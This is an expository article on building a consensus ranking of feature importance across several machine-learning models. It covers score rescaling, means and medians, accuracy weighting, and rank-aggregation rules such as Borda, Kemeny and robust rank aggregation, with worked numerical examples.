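# Consensus feature importance across many models: average scores, average ranks and vote counts

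## What is feature importance, and why do good models disagree about it?

Consensus feature importance is a single ranking of a dataset's input variables that combines the results of several predictive models. Analysts use it when they have trained several models for the same task and want one answer about which inputs matter. For example, a hospital might train a logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes), a random forest (a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees) and a neural network to predict which patients will return within a month. The three models may be about equally accurate and still differ in which variables rank highest.

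All three are classifiers, programs that take a description of a case and return a category or a probability for each category. The description consists of features, which are input variables such as a patient's age or a text's vocabulary richness. An importance score measures how much a model relies on a feature over a whole dataset. An attribution is the signed contribution of a feature to a single prediction, so the same feature can raise one patient's predicted risk and lower another's.

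### How analysts score a feature

A linear model predicts with a weighted sum, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ. Once the features share a common scale, the size of the coefficient, |βⱼ|, can serve directly as the importance of feature j. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, regard the coefficient as a clear and unambiguous measure for such models, though they acknowledge that this is debatable.

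Decision trees have no coefficients. A tree splits the data repeatedly on single features, and a good split leaves groups in which one category dominates. The impurity decrease of feature j adds up the gains from every split on that feature:

impurity decrease of j = Σₜ (nₜ / n) · Δ(t)

Here t runs over the splits that use feature j, nₜ is the number of the n cases that reach split t, and Δ(t) is the decrease in impurity (how mixed the categories are) at that split. For a forest, the score is the mean over its trees.

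Two other scores work for any kind of model, because they need only its errors. Permutation importance is the rise in error when an analyst shuffles the values of one feature among the cases. Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) is the rise in error when the analyst retrains the model without the feature:

permutation importance of j = error of f with feature j shuffled − error of f

LOCO of j = error of f₋ⱼ − error of f

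where f₋ⱼ is the retrained model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, point out that LOCO compares two fitted models, and so describes the training algorithm more than either model. They also write permutation importance as a ratio of the two errors, in which case 1 means no reliance at all.

The SHAP value is an attribution. It rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S keep the values of the case at hand and all others take values from a background sample. The SHAP value of feature j is then

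φⱼ(x) = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ]

with the sum over all sets S that leave out j. Suppose a model with two features has an average output of 0.30. For one applicant, the age alone brings the output to 0.50, the income alone to 0.40, and both together to 0.70. Age adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. Income gets 0.15, and the two values sum to the 0.40 by which this applicant differs from the average. The mean absolute SHAP value, (1/n) Σᵢ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|, drops the signs and averages over the dataset, which makes an importance score out of attributions.

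The choice among these scores can change the ranking even for a single model. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, trained a random forest on 731 days of bicycle rentals. It explained 90% of the variance in new data, yet permutation importance and LOCO ranked its features differently. Both calculations were correct, but permutation importance shuffles a feature, which breaks its link with the other features, while LOCO retrains the model without the feature, so the others can partly replace the information it provided.

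### The Rashomon effect

Even when an analyst computes the same score in the same way for every model, the rankings often conflict. Breiman (2001) called the cause the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same incident. His simplest example was a linear regression limited to five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of them give an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration, and only one variable appeared in more than one of them.

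The observation is older than the name. Breiman quoted a 1989 textbook by McCullagh and Nelder, according to which data often point "with almost equal emphasis on several possible models". He added an argument based on this observation. As Rudin (2025) puts it in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, statisticians who try to model how the data arose cannot determine which of many equally good models generated them.

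Fisher and colleagues turned the idea into a set that researchers can study. Their Rashomon set contains every model in a class F whose expected error is at most a tolerance ε above that of a reference model:

R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(reference) + ε }

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) uses a fixed limit on the error instead. Under both definitions, the set contains every model of a given class whose error is below a threshold, so its contents depend on the class and threshold the analyst picks. For a few simple classes, algorithms can search or list the whole set. For the rest, researchers train a number of models and treat the good ones as a sample from it.

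*Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) sorts the causes into three groups. Statistical causes arise when data are few or noisy, so that models that actually differ look the same in the sample. Structural causes include unmeasured variables and error surfaces with many separate low points. Procedural causes come from the training algorithm and the analyst's decision to consider only certain kinds of model. Only the statistical causes fade as the dataset grows, so more data may not make the models' feature rankings agree.

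### Seeds, samples and algorithms

Chance in training is enough to produce different models. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same three-variable data, each time from different random starting weights. He found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, and each gave a different picture of the data.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of this kind of chance. Network training usually involves random starting weights, a random order of the training cases, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained pools of 100 networks in which only one of these varied, and further pools in which all three did. They used three tabular datasets, with 21, 64 and 617 features, and two collections of images. From each pool they kept the networks whose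 accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best one's, and they varied this tolerance from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. They then compared attributions between pairs of networks, using only the cases that both networks put in the same category. They measured agreement by top-k overlap, the number of features that two top-k lists share, divided by k. They set k at 5, 10, 20 and 25% of the features.

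Average accuracy hardly depended on whether the starting weights, the order or the dropout varied. On the 617-feature dataset of spoken letters, with the smallest batches, it was 86.2% for varying weights, 86.4% for varying order and 86.3% for varying dropout. But on the tabular data, the attributions generally overlapped least when the starting weights varied, alone or together with everything else, and more when only the order or the dropout varied. Four attribution methods gave broadly the same pattern. The differences were smaller on the images, but the images also went to a different type of network, so the experiment doesn't show whether the data or the architecture was responsible. The number of near-equal models was a poor guide to their agreement. On the tabular data, varying the weights usually left the fewest networks within the tolerance, and these agreed least.

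Apicella and colleagues compared attributions for single predictions, but two networks can differ on those and still have similar importance scores over a whole dataset. Results for whole datasets are mixed. In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2025) represented each retrained network by one vector of SHAP values and looked for clusters. On a census benchmark for predicting income, networks with nearly identical accuracy fell into distinct groups, and an average across such groups may not describe any of the networks. On a breast cancer benchmark, the networks formed only one group. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), a study of elite football, found that SHAP rankings changed little with the random seed. The mean rank correlation between runs, where 1 means identical order, was 0.990 for a random forest and 0.909 for a neural network.

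Importance scores also vary with the data sample. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the training cases could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. Random forests are more stable than single trees, provided the dataset is large. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) reports random forest importances over 100 random splits of three datasets. The standard deviation of each top-ten score was below 12% of its mean on the large dataset, but between 18% and 41% on a small one. The second and third features on that small dataset had mean scores of 0.073 and 0.064, with standard deviations of 0.030 and 0.016, so a new split could easily swap their ranks.

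*Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* (2026) compares the two sources of disagreement for random forests on six datasets. Under a common accuracy-based score, agreement on the top feature was 0.378 when only the seeds changed and 0.301 when the runs used different 80% subsamples of the training data. Changing the seeds alone therefore removed most of the agreement. This was a hard test, though, because the forests ranked only the candidates left after one to ten leading features had been selected.

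Differences between algorithms add to this. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained six models to predict whether medical supplies travelled by air or by surface. They compared the models' top-five feature lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. When they retrained the same algorithm with a new seed and a new split, the mean similarity was 0.80 for boosted trees (trees built in sequence, each correcting the ones before), 0.76 for a random forest and 0.38 for a baseline neural network. Between different models, the mean was 0.44, roughly equivalent to sharing three of five features. The least similar pair scored 0.11 and shared only one feature.

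The linear model and the smaller networks relied more on the destination country, while the tree ensembles and the largest network relied more on quantity, price and weight. The disagreement was real rather than a by-product of SHAP, since replacing a model's five top features with their averages moved its predictions by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for five random features. But accuracy ranged from 83.3% to 86.8% across the six models, and those that favoured quantity, price and weight were more accurate, so part of the disagreement was between better and worse models.

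### The table of models and features

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models with closer accuracies in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. They trained several classifiers to predict default from 23 features of credit histories. Four of these were boosted trees, a support vector machine (which separates the categories with a curved boundary), a logistic regression and a two-layer additive risk model. Their test accuracies were 72.3, 72.7, 73.1 and 73.8%, each with a margin of about two points. The table below gives permutation importance as a ratio, so 1.18 means the model's loss rises by 18% when the feature is scrambled.

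| Feature | Boosted trees | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Additive risk model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External risk estimate | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Credit inquiries in the last six months | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| Revolving debt as a share of the credit limit | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.23 | 1.00 |

Every consensus method starts from a table like this one, with models as columns, features as rows and a score in each cell. A consensus rule turns the table into one column, and different rules can give different columns. Averaging each row gives 1.090 for the external risk estimate, 1.030 for inquiries and 1.095 for revolving debt, so revolving debt narrowly comes first. Counting first places puts the external risk estimate first, with two to one for each of the others. This state, in which first places are spread over many features and none has more than half, is called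 fragmentation.

### Three questions for a consensus

Whether either column is a good answer depends on the question, and there are at least three that an analyst may have in mind.

One meaning of feature importance is what these particular models rely on, which Verdinelli and Wasserman call algorithmic importance. An auditor who must explain a deployed system's decisions needs to know this. Permutation importance and SHAP values address it directly, since both probe the fitted model.

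Feature importance can also mean how much a feature helps predict the outcome in the world, which Verdinelli and Wasserman call population importance. They distinguish it from causal importance, which concerns what would happen if someone changed the feature. An importance score can correctly describe what a model relies on and still be wrong about what predicts the outcome. Ewald and colleagues showed this with simulated data in which two features, x₁ and a near-copy x₂, had nothing to do with the outcome. A linear model with interaction terms explained 99.7% of the variance but contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. The two parts of this term cancel as long as the features move together. Shuffling either feature breaks the cancellation and raises the error, so both got a positive permutation importance.

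The remaining question is which features to keep for later use. A doctor, for example, may want to know whether a blood test is worth ordering when other results are already available. A feature can predict the outcome well and still add nothing to the others. In the same simulation, x₃ carried information about the outcome, but only through x₄, a noisy copy of x₃. The outcome formula used x₄ and x₅, so x₃ added nothing once both had been measured.

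The credit table shows how much good models can disagree. The logistic regression relies most on revolving debt, which also has the highest average in the table. But the additive risk model is at least as accurate and doesn't rely on revolving debt (its score is 1.00), so a lender who adopts that model could stop collecting it.

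## How are importance scores from different models rescaled and averaged?

The most direct way to combine importance scores is to average each feature's scores across models, but this makes sense only if the scores share a unit, and often they don't. A logistic regression's coefficients are in log-odds (the logarithm of the predicted odds), while a forest's impurity decreases are in units of impurity. SHAP values have the unit of the model's output, which is often log-odds for boosted trees and a probability for a forest.

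Suppose a logistic regression has mean absolute SHAP values of 1.20 for age and 0.40 for income, in log-odds. Two forests each have 0.02 for age and 0.10 for income, in probability. The raw averages are 0.41 for age and 0.20 for income. Age ranks first because the log-odds values are larger, even though income scores five times as high as age in both forests. *WISCA* (2025), a paper on combining the results of several explanation methods, warns of this bias in averages of unnormalised scores.

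### Three ways to rescale

Let Iⱼₘ be the importance of feature j in model m, and let k run over all the features of that model. The usual remedies are:

sum scaling: Iⱼₘ / Σₖ Iₖₘ

maximum scaling: Iⱼₘ / maxₖ Iₖₘ

min-max scaling: (Iⱼₘ − minₖ Iₖₘ) / (maxₖ Iₖₘ − minₖ Iₖₘ)

Sum scaling turns each model's scores into shares of their total. It assumes that total importance is the same in every model, and it requires non-negative scores. Dropping a few features from the table raises the shares of the rest, by more in some models than in others.

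Maximum scaling gives every model's top feature a score of 1, even if one model loses 20 points of accuracy without its top feature and another loses two.

Min-max scaling also moves the lowest score to 0. This removes negative scores, which permutation importance can produce by chance, but it is only appropriate if each model's lowest-scoring feature is worthless. It can also exaggerate tiny differences. Scores of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 become 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, whereas maximum scaling gives 1, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.92.

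### How the scaling can reverse a ranking

In a example with three models and four features, model 1 gives features A, B, C and D scores of 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 and 0, while models 2 and 3 each give them 0.05, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.30. Each model's scores already sum to one, so sum scaling doesn't change them. Maximum scaling divides model 1's scores by 0.80 and the other models' scores by 0.35.

| Feature | Model 1, share | Models 2 and 3, share | Average share | Model 1, divided by 0.80 | Models 2 and 3, divided by 0.35 | Average after maximum scaling |
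|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.300 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.429 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.283 | 0.188 | 1 | 0.729 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.217 | 0.063 | 0.857 | 0.592 |
| D | 0 | 0.30 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.857 | 0.571 |

A leads the average share and comes last after maximum scaling. Min-max scaling also puts it last, with 0.333 against 0.729 for B.

Sum scaling favours a feature that dominates one model. A's share is 0.65 higher than B's in model 1 and 0.30 lower in each of the other two, a total of 0.60, so A has the higher average even though B has the larger share in two of the three models.

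Maximum scaling gives extra weight to models whose scores are similar across features. After each model's scores are divided by their maximum, model 1's add up to 1.25 and those of models 2 and 3 to 2.86 each. Averaging these scaled scores is equivalent to taking a weighted average of the shares, with 18% of the weight on model 1 and 41% on each of the others.

Urbanowicz, Suri and colleagues (2020), in *A Rigorous Machine Learning Analysis Pipeline for Biomedical Binary Classification*, recommended dividing each algorithm's scores by their sum, because dividing by the maximum can give one algorithm a disproportionate part of the total. This happens when an algorithm scores all features about equally, so that every scaled score is near 1.

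Whether that is a fault depends on why the scores are flat. A model that has learned almost nothing can have flat scores because none of its features helps much. An accurate model that draws on many features can also have flat scores, and then there is no obvious reason to prefer the model that depends on a single feature.

Rescaling can change the leader even when the scores had a common unit to begin with. In the credit data of Rudin and colleagues, all scores were relative increases in loss, and the raw average put revolving debt just ahead of the external risk estimate. If the increases for the three listed features are rescaled within each model, the external risk estimate leads, by 0.385 to 0.354 with sum scaling and by 0.553 to 0.492 with maximum scaling. The logistic regression's 23% increase for revolving debt, the largest in the table, no longer counts for more than the other models'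 largest increases. (Rescaling over all of the models' features would give different numbers.)

### Means, medians and zeros

The arithmetic mean is not the only way to combine the rescaled scores. *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus* (2023) also considers the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores, and the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Both are less sensitive than the arithmetic mean to one very high score. Applied to the shares in the example, they give:

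| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.300 | 0.283 | 0.217 | 0.200 |
| Geometric mean | 0.126 | 0.264 | 0.165 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.073 | 0.242 | 0.113 | undefined |
| Median | 0.050 | 0.350 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

A leads only under the arithmetic mean. Another advantage of the geometric mean is that it always gives the same order after sum scaling and maximum scaling, because dividing all of one model's scores by a constant divides every feature's geometric mean by the same factor. The harmonic mean lacks this property, putting C ahead of A after sum scaling but A ahead of C after maximum scaling (0.200 against 0.164).

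The main objection to both means is that they handle zeros badly. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so model 1 alone puts D last, although D scores as high as C in models 2 and 3. The harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Zeros are common, since a tree may never split on a feature and some linear models set coefficients to exactly zero. An analyst can replace the zero with a small constant, but the result then depends heavily on the constant. D's geometric mean is 0.045 with a constant of 0.001 and 0.097 with 0.01. Negative scores are also a problem for both means, and signed attributions can cancel even in an arithmetic mean.

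Zeros from fewer than half of the models do not pull the median down to zero. But the median also doesn't reflect how strongly a minority of models relies on a feature. Feature A's median would still be 0.05 if model 1 gave it 0.06 instead of 0.80.

Some analysts use averaged scores only to break ties. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) orders features by their median rank across three models and uses the mean normalised SHAP score when two features tie.

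### STREAMLINE's composite importance plot

STREAMLINE is an open-source program that trains and compares many classifiers on tables of biomedical data with two possible outcomes. It grew out of the 2020 pipeline, whose scores needed rescaling because three of its nine algorithms supplied built-in scores and the other six used LOCO. Urbanowicz, Cui and colleagues (2022) made permutation importance the default for every algorithm in *STREAMLINE* but kept the rescaling.

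The program's main summary of importance is a bar chart with one bar per feature. STREAMLINE's source code builds it as follows:

1. Each algorithm trains one model on each of several overlapping parts of the data (ten by default in the 2022 release), and the program computes the importance of every feature in every model.
2. For each algorithm and feature, the program takes the median importance over these models.
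3. It sets medians at or below zero to zero and divides the rest by the algorithm's highest median.
4. It gives each algorithm the weight w = (b − 0.5) / 0.5, where b is the algorithm's median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies within the two outcome groups, so guessing scores 0.5. Algorithms at or below 0.5 get no weight.
5. It multiplies the rescaled scores by the weights and stacks them, with one coloured segment per algorithm. The tallest bars come first, up to 40 by default.

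Each bar's height is a weighted sum of scores after maximum scaling. With equal weights, the three-model example would produce the order B, C, D, A. The code still contains a function for sum scaling, with a comment noting that it can change the order of the bars, but the lines for drawing that version are inactive.

A zero in this chart can also come from screening before any model is trained. The program can discard features that two quick methods rate as uninformative, and it records an importance of zero for each one. A feature discarded in more than half of the data splits therefore has a median importance of zero for every algorithm. Urbanowicz, Bandhey and colleagues (2023), in *STREAMLINE*, found that the default screening removed predictive features from simulated data in which the outcome depended on a combination of four or five features.

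### The COVID-19 relevance score

*Extracting a COVID-19 signature from a multi-omic dataset* (Bauvin, Godon and colleagues, 2025) used a similar weighting to search for markers of infection in blood samples. The study included 478 hospital patients, of whom 375 had COVID-19 and 103 had symptoms but tested negative. The data included each patient's levels of 5,284 proteins and 896 metabolites (small molecules such as amino acids and lipids).

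They split the patients ten times into a training set of 80% and a test set of 20%. On each split they trained a pool of classifiers that produce importance scores of their own, including decision trees, boosted trees, random forests and sets of logical rules. They measured balanced accuracy on the test patients and combined the importance scores of the ten splits. The relevance of feature j is then

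rⱼ = Σ_c n(s_c) · F_cⱼ

where F_cⱼ is the importance of feature j in classifier c and s_c is the classifier's balanced accuracy. The weight n(s_c) is (s_c − r) / (m − r), with r the score of random guessing and m the maximum score, and it is zero for classifiers worse than guessing. Bauvin and colleagues call the result a weighted average. The formula is a sum, but dividing it by the total weight would not change the order.

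They applied the formula to the proteins, the metabolites and both together, and cut each ranking where the relevance dropped noticeably. This left 19 proteins, 17 metabolites and a combined list of 29 features. Two antiviral response proteins, MX1 and ISG15, ranked highest in the combined list with relevances of 0.053 and 0.045, while the next feature had only 0.011. Classifiers retrained on the 29 features had the best balanced accuracy in the study, though all the results came from a single group of patients.

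Unlike STREAMLINE, the method has no stated step for rescaling importance scores. This does not matter if every classifier's scores already sum to one, as those of tree ensembles do in common software. Otherwise, a classifier with larger scores has more influence than its accuracy warrants.

The weighting also does not remove features that predict the outcome for uninteresting reasons. The metabolite list includes azithromycin, an antibiotic that doctors often gave to COVID-19 patients during the pandemic. Including it can make a classifier more accurate without revealing anything about the biology of the disease.

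### What accuracy weights change

Accuracy weights are most useful when some models are much worse than others, because they reduce the effect of the worse models' errors on the average. Most of the classifiers in the COVID-19 study had a balanced accuracy above 70%, and the best reached almost 90%. A classifier at 87% gets 1.85 times the weight of one at 70%. When Urbanowicz and colleagues demonstrated STREAMLINE on a simulated genetic dataset in 2022, the best algorithms ranked the four predictive features highest, but a less accurate random forest ranked a noise feature first.

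Weights can also restore information that rescaling removes. Shuffling a feature can hardly lower a classifier's balanced accuracy below 0.5, the level of random guessing, so a classifier at 0.55 can lose about 0.05 at most, while one at 0.75 can lose about 0.25. Raw permutation scores therefore tend to be smaller for weak models. Maximum scaling removes this difference, and STREAMLINE restores it by giving these two models weights of 0.10 and 0.50.

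When the models score within a few points of each other, the weights change little. In 2023, Urbanowicz and colleagues applied 14 algorithms to sleep apnoea data. For moderate or severe apnoea, the best median balanced accuracy was 0.694 on the dataset they examined most closely, which corresponds to a weight of 0.39. An algorithm scoring three percentage points lower would have a weight of 0.33, or 85% as much. The weighted consensus also differed from the ranking of the neural network, which was the best algorithm on another performance measure. The two top-ten lists shared seven features, and Asian race appeared only in the neural network's list.

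A small difference in accuracy can still matter when two features are nearly tied, as A and B are in the three-model example with sum scaling. Suppose the analyst uses STREAMLINE's weights, and models 2 and 3 each have a balanced accuracy of 0.70. If model 1 scores 0.69, A stays ahead of B. If it scores 0.68, B overtakes A, by 0.288 to 0.283. With maximum scaling, model 1 would need a balanced accuracy above 0.92 to bring A level with B. In this example, the choice of scaling matters far more than any realistic difference in accuracy.

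A difference of one or two points in accuracy may also be noise. The accuracies of the four credit models differed by less than their margins of error, so weights based on them would partly reflect which cases happened to be in the test set. Another option is to set a minimum accuracy, as Fisher and colleagues do, and weight all models above it equally. This excludes the poor models and keeps chance differences in accuracy among the good ones from deciding a near-tie.

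## What does an average rank show, and what does it hide?

The scaling problem disappears if the analyst averages positions instead of scores. Each model's scores put the features in order, with rank 1 for the most important. The mean rank of feature j over M models is then

mean rank of j = (1/M) Σₘ rⱼₘ

where rⱼₘ is the feature's rank in model m. Tied features usually share the average of the positions they occupy.

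Ranking features by their average rank always gives the same order as a Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. In a Borda count, a candidate gets one point from each voter for every candidate that the voter ranks lower. If the models are the voters and the p features are the candidates, a feature at rank r gets p − r points from that model. Its total over M models is M × (p − mean rank), which rises as the mean rank falls.

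Rescaling a model's scores by dividing them all by a positive number, or subtracting the same amount from each, doesn't change their ranks. In the three-model example of the previous section, model 1 has the order A, B, C, D. The other two models put B first, C and D joint second (rank 2.5 each) and A last. The mean ranks are 1.33 for B, 2.67 for C and 3.00 for both A and D, whichever scaling the analyst uses. Setting negative scores to zero, as STREAMLINE does, can change the ranks because it can turn unequal scores into ties.

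In Rudin and colleagues' credit data, the mean ranks among the three listed features are 1.63 for the external risk estimate, 2.00 for revolving debt and 2.38 for inquiries. Revolving debt had the highest raw average by a narrow margin, but it comes second by mean rank because the logistic regression's unusually large score for it counts only as one first place.

### What ranks discard

Ranks keep the order of the importance scores but drop the distances between them. A model with scores of 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 and 0 has the same ranks as one with scores of 0.26, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23. In the first model the leading feature is far ahead, while in the second a new random seed could easily change the whole order. The average rank gives both orders the same weight.

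An average rank also gives every step equal weight, so dropping from first to second place changes a feature's average as much as dropping from 41st to 42nd. Other point scales give more weight to the top ranks. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) gives a feature 1/r² points for rank r, so a first place is worth four second places. The paper merges the results of three explanation methods for single predictions of one random forest, but the same scale would work for several models.

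### Median rank and the Kemeny ranking

A single unusual model can move a mean rank a long way. Suppose three models rank four features as follows:

| Feature | Models 1 and 2 | Model 3 | Mean rank | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Income | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Debt | 3 | 2 | 2.67 | 3 |
| Region | 4 | 3 | 3.67 | 4 |

Income has the best mean rank, although two of the three models rank age above it. Age has the best median rank, and would still have it whether model 3 ranked age second or last. The median is therefore resistant to outliers, but it also doesn't show when there is one.

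The mathematician John Kemeny proposed the Kemeny ranking in 1959. For every possible order of the features, the analyst counts the pairs that each model ranks the other way round and adds up the counts. The Kemeny ranking is the order with the lowest total. Here the order age, income, debt, region has a total of 3, all from model 3. Putting income ahead of age raises the total to 4, because models 1 and 2 each rank one pair the other way round and model 3 ranks two that way. The Kemeny ranking therefore also puts age first.

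There is a statistical argument for this rule. Suppose a true order exists, and each model orders any given pair correctly with the same probability, above one half, and independently of everything else. The economist Peyton Young showed that the Kemeny ranking is then the most likely true order. But models trained on the same data tend to make the same errors, so the independence assumption rarely holds. The Kemeny ranking is also hard to compute for long lists. Four features have 24 possible orders, but 20 have more than two quintillion, and the problem is NP-hard, which means a fast exact method probably doesn't exist.

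Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with more than two alternatives, no rule can turn every possible combination of rankings into a single order while meeting three conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, no single voter always decides, and the order of any two alternatives depends only on how the voters rank those two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes that the Borda count breaks the last condition.

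The order of two features can therefore depend on which others are in the table. If the analyst deletes debt and region from the example, age has ranks 1, 1 and 2 and income has ranks 2, 2 and 1. Age now leads with an average rank of 1.33 to income's 1.67, although every model still places the two in the same order as before. The theorem doesn't apply to average scores, because they use more than the order of the features, but the scores must be on a common scale.

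### Robust rank aggregation

Robust rank aggregation, which Kolde and colleagues published in 2012 for merging lists of genes, compares a feature's ranks with those it would get from models that ordered the features at random. It works in four steps:

1. Divide each rank by the number of features, so that it lies between 0 and 1.
2. Sort the feature's M values from smallest to largest, u₁ to u_M.
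3. For each k from 1 to M, calculate the probability βₖ that at least k of M random values would be no larger than uₖ.
4. Take the smallest of these probabilities as the feature's score, and put the features with the lowest scores first.

The probability in the third step comes from the binomial distribution:

βₖ = Σₗ [ M! / (l! (M − l)!) ] · uₖˡ · (1 − uₖ)ᴹ⁻ˡ, with l running from k to M

Because the score is the smallest of the M probabilities, a feature can do well even if some models rank it low. Multiplying the score by M gives a conservative p-value. Biologists still use the method. *MetaOmixTools* (2026), a web program for combining lists of genes or proteins, applies it to lists that contain only an order, and also offers the median and geometric mean of the ranks.

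In *Brain Age Prediction With Morphological Features Using Deep Neural Networks*, Lombardi, Monaco and colleagues (2021) used the method on brain scans of 2,170 healthy people. They predicted each person's age from 389 measurements, such as the thickness and volume of brain regions. Their four algorithms were a support vector regression, a random forest, a deep neural network and a lasso (a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero). Each algorithm had its own kind of importance score, so the raw scores were not comparable.

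They split the training data into ten parts, trained on nine, and repeated this until they had 100 rankings per algorithm. Robust rank aggregation merged each set of 100 into one list. They then compared the four lists instead of merging them. The top tens of the neural network and the lasso had a Jaccard similarity of around 70%, or about eight shared features out of ten. The random forest and the support vector regression were about as similar to each other. The overlap fell when they extended the lists to 20 and 30 features. A single list made from all 400 rankings would have hidden these differences.

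The comparison with random order is a weak test here because any two training sets from the same ten-part split share eight of their nine parts. Their rankings are similar partly because of this overlap. A low score shows that a feature's high ranks are not random, but it does not show that the feature would rank as high in a new sample of people.

### Three rules on the same 808 features

*Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* shows how much the choice of rule can matter when there are hundreds of features. Lipid nanoparticles are tiny fat capsules that carry RNA medicines, and most of them end up in the liver. The study trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost (a program for boosted trees) to predict which of 476 formulations would accumulate mainly outside the liver.

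The consensus order follows the median of each feature's three ranks, so the sum scaling of the SHAP scores mattered only for breaking ties. But the top six features were three tied pairs, with median ranks of 5, 6 and 7.

The table below gives the published ranks and medians of four features, along with mean ranks and robust rank aggregation scores (in millionths) calculated from those ranks.

| Feature | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | Median | Mean | Robust rank aggregation |
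|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic surface property (VSA EState5) | 17 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 8.7 | 9 |
| Percentage of sterol | 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 5.7 | 1 |
| Molecular complexity (BertzCT) | 735 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 250 | 369 |
| Molecular connectivity (BalabanJ) | 7 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 19 | 81 |

The published consensus ranked the surface property first and the percentage of sterol fifth. By mean rank, the percentage of sterol would come first among all 808 features. The consensus also ranked molecular complexity seventh and connectivity eighth, but mean rank and robust rank aggregation both place connectivity ahead of molecular complexity.

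The rank of 735 is a tied rank, the average of positions 662 to 808, which suggests that the logistic regression gave 147 features an importance of zero. The mean rank of 250 for complexity therefore reflects mainly how many features the dataset contained. With five useful features and three useless ones, the same zero would have moved complexity down only a few places. The median avoids this problem, but it hides the fact that one of the three models did not use the feature.

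With three models, any two that agree can determine the median rank. Here two of the three were tree ensembles, and their top tens shared six features. The top tens of the random forest and the logistic regression shared only one, the percentage of sterol. Four of the top 20 consensus features had rank 735 in the logistic regression. The study describes "substantial agreement" among the three models' highest-ranked features, but the published ranks support this much better for the two tree ensembles than for all three models.

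The study also retrained each model on the 20 consensus features alone. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random case from one category a higher score than a random case from the other. The random forest stayed at 0.866 and XGBoost fell from 0.874 to 0.851, but the logistic regression fell from 0.839 to 0.724. The logistic regression may have fallen the most because the list mostly reflects what the tree ensembles use. A linear model may also need more features. With 40, the logistic regression recovered only to 0.775.

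### Near-equal means in the electrospinning study

A feature can have a middling mean rank because all the models rank it near the middle, or because half rank it near the top and half near the bottom. A study of electrospinning, which uses high voltage to draw a polymer solution into very thin fibres, contains examples of both.

Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, trained 21 models on 96 experiments to predict average fibre diameter from four features: the solution's concentration and flow rate, the voltage, and the distance from the needle tip to the collector. The models included linear models, tree ensembles, support vector machines, neural networks and nearest-neighbour models. Mahdian and colleagues ranked the features in each model by mean absolute SHAP value and published the mean and standard deviation of each feature's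 rank.

Concentration had a mean rank of 1.000 and a standard deviation of 0, so it came first in every model. The other three features had similar means of 2.905, 3.000 and 3.095, but their means and standard deviations together are enough to calculate how often each one came second, third and last.

Let a, b and c be the numbers of second, third and last places of a feature. They must add up to 21. Measured from third place, a second place counts as −1 and a last place as +1, which gives two more equations:

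c − a = 21 × (mean − 3)

a + c = 21 × [ (standard deviation)² + (mean − 3)² ]

For the flow rate, the first equation gives −2 and the second gives 18, after rounding. So a is 10, c is 8, and the remaining 3 places are third places. The same calculation for the other features completes the table:

| Feature | Mean rank | Standard deviation | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
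| Concentration | 1.000 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow rate | 2.905 | 0.921 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Voltage | 3.000 | 0.926 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Distance | 3.095 | 0.526 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 4 |

The columns for second, third and last place each add up to 21, as they should. The equations use the population standard deviation, which divides by 21. Dividing by 20 instead would not give whole numbers.

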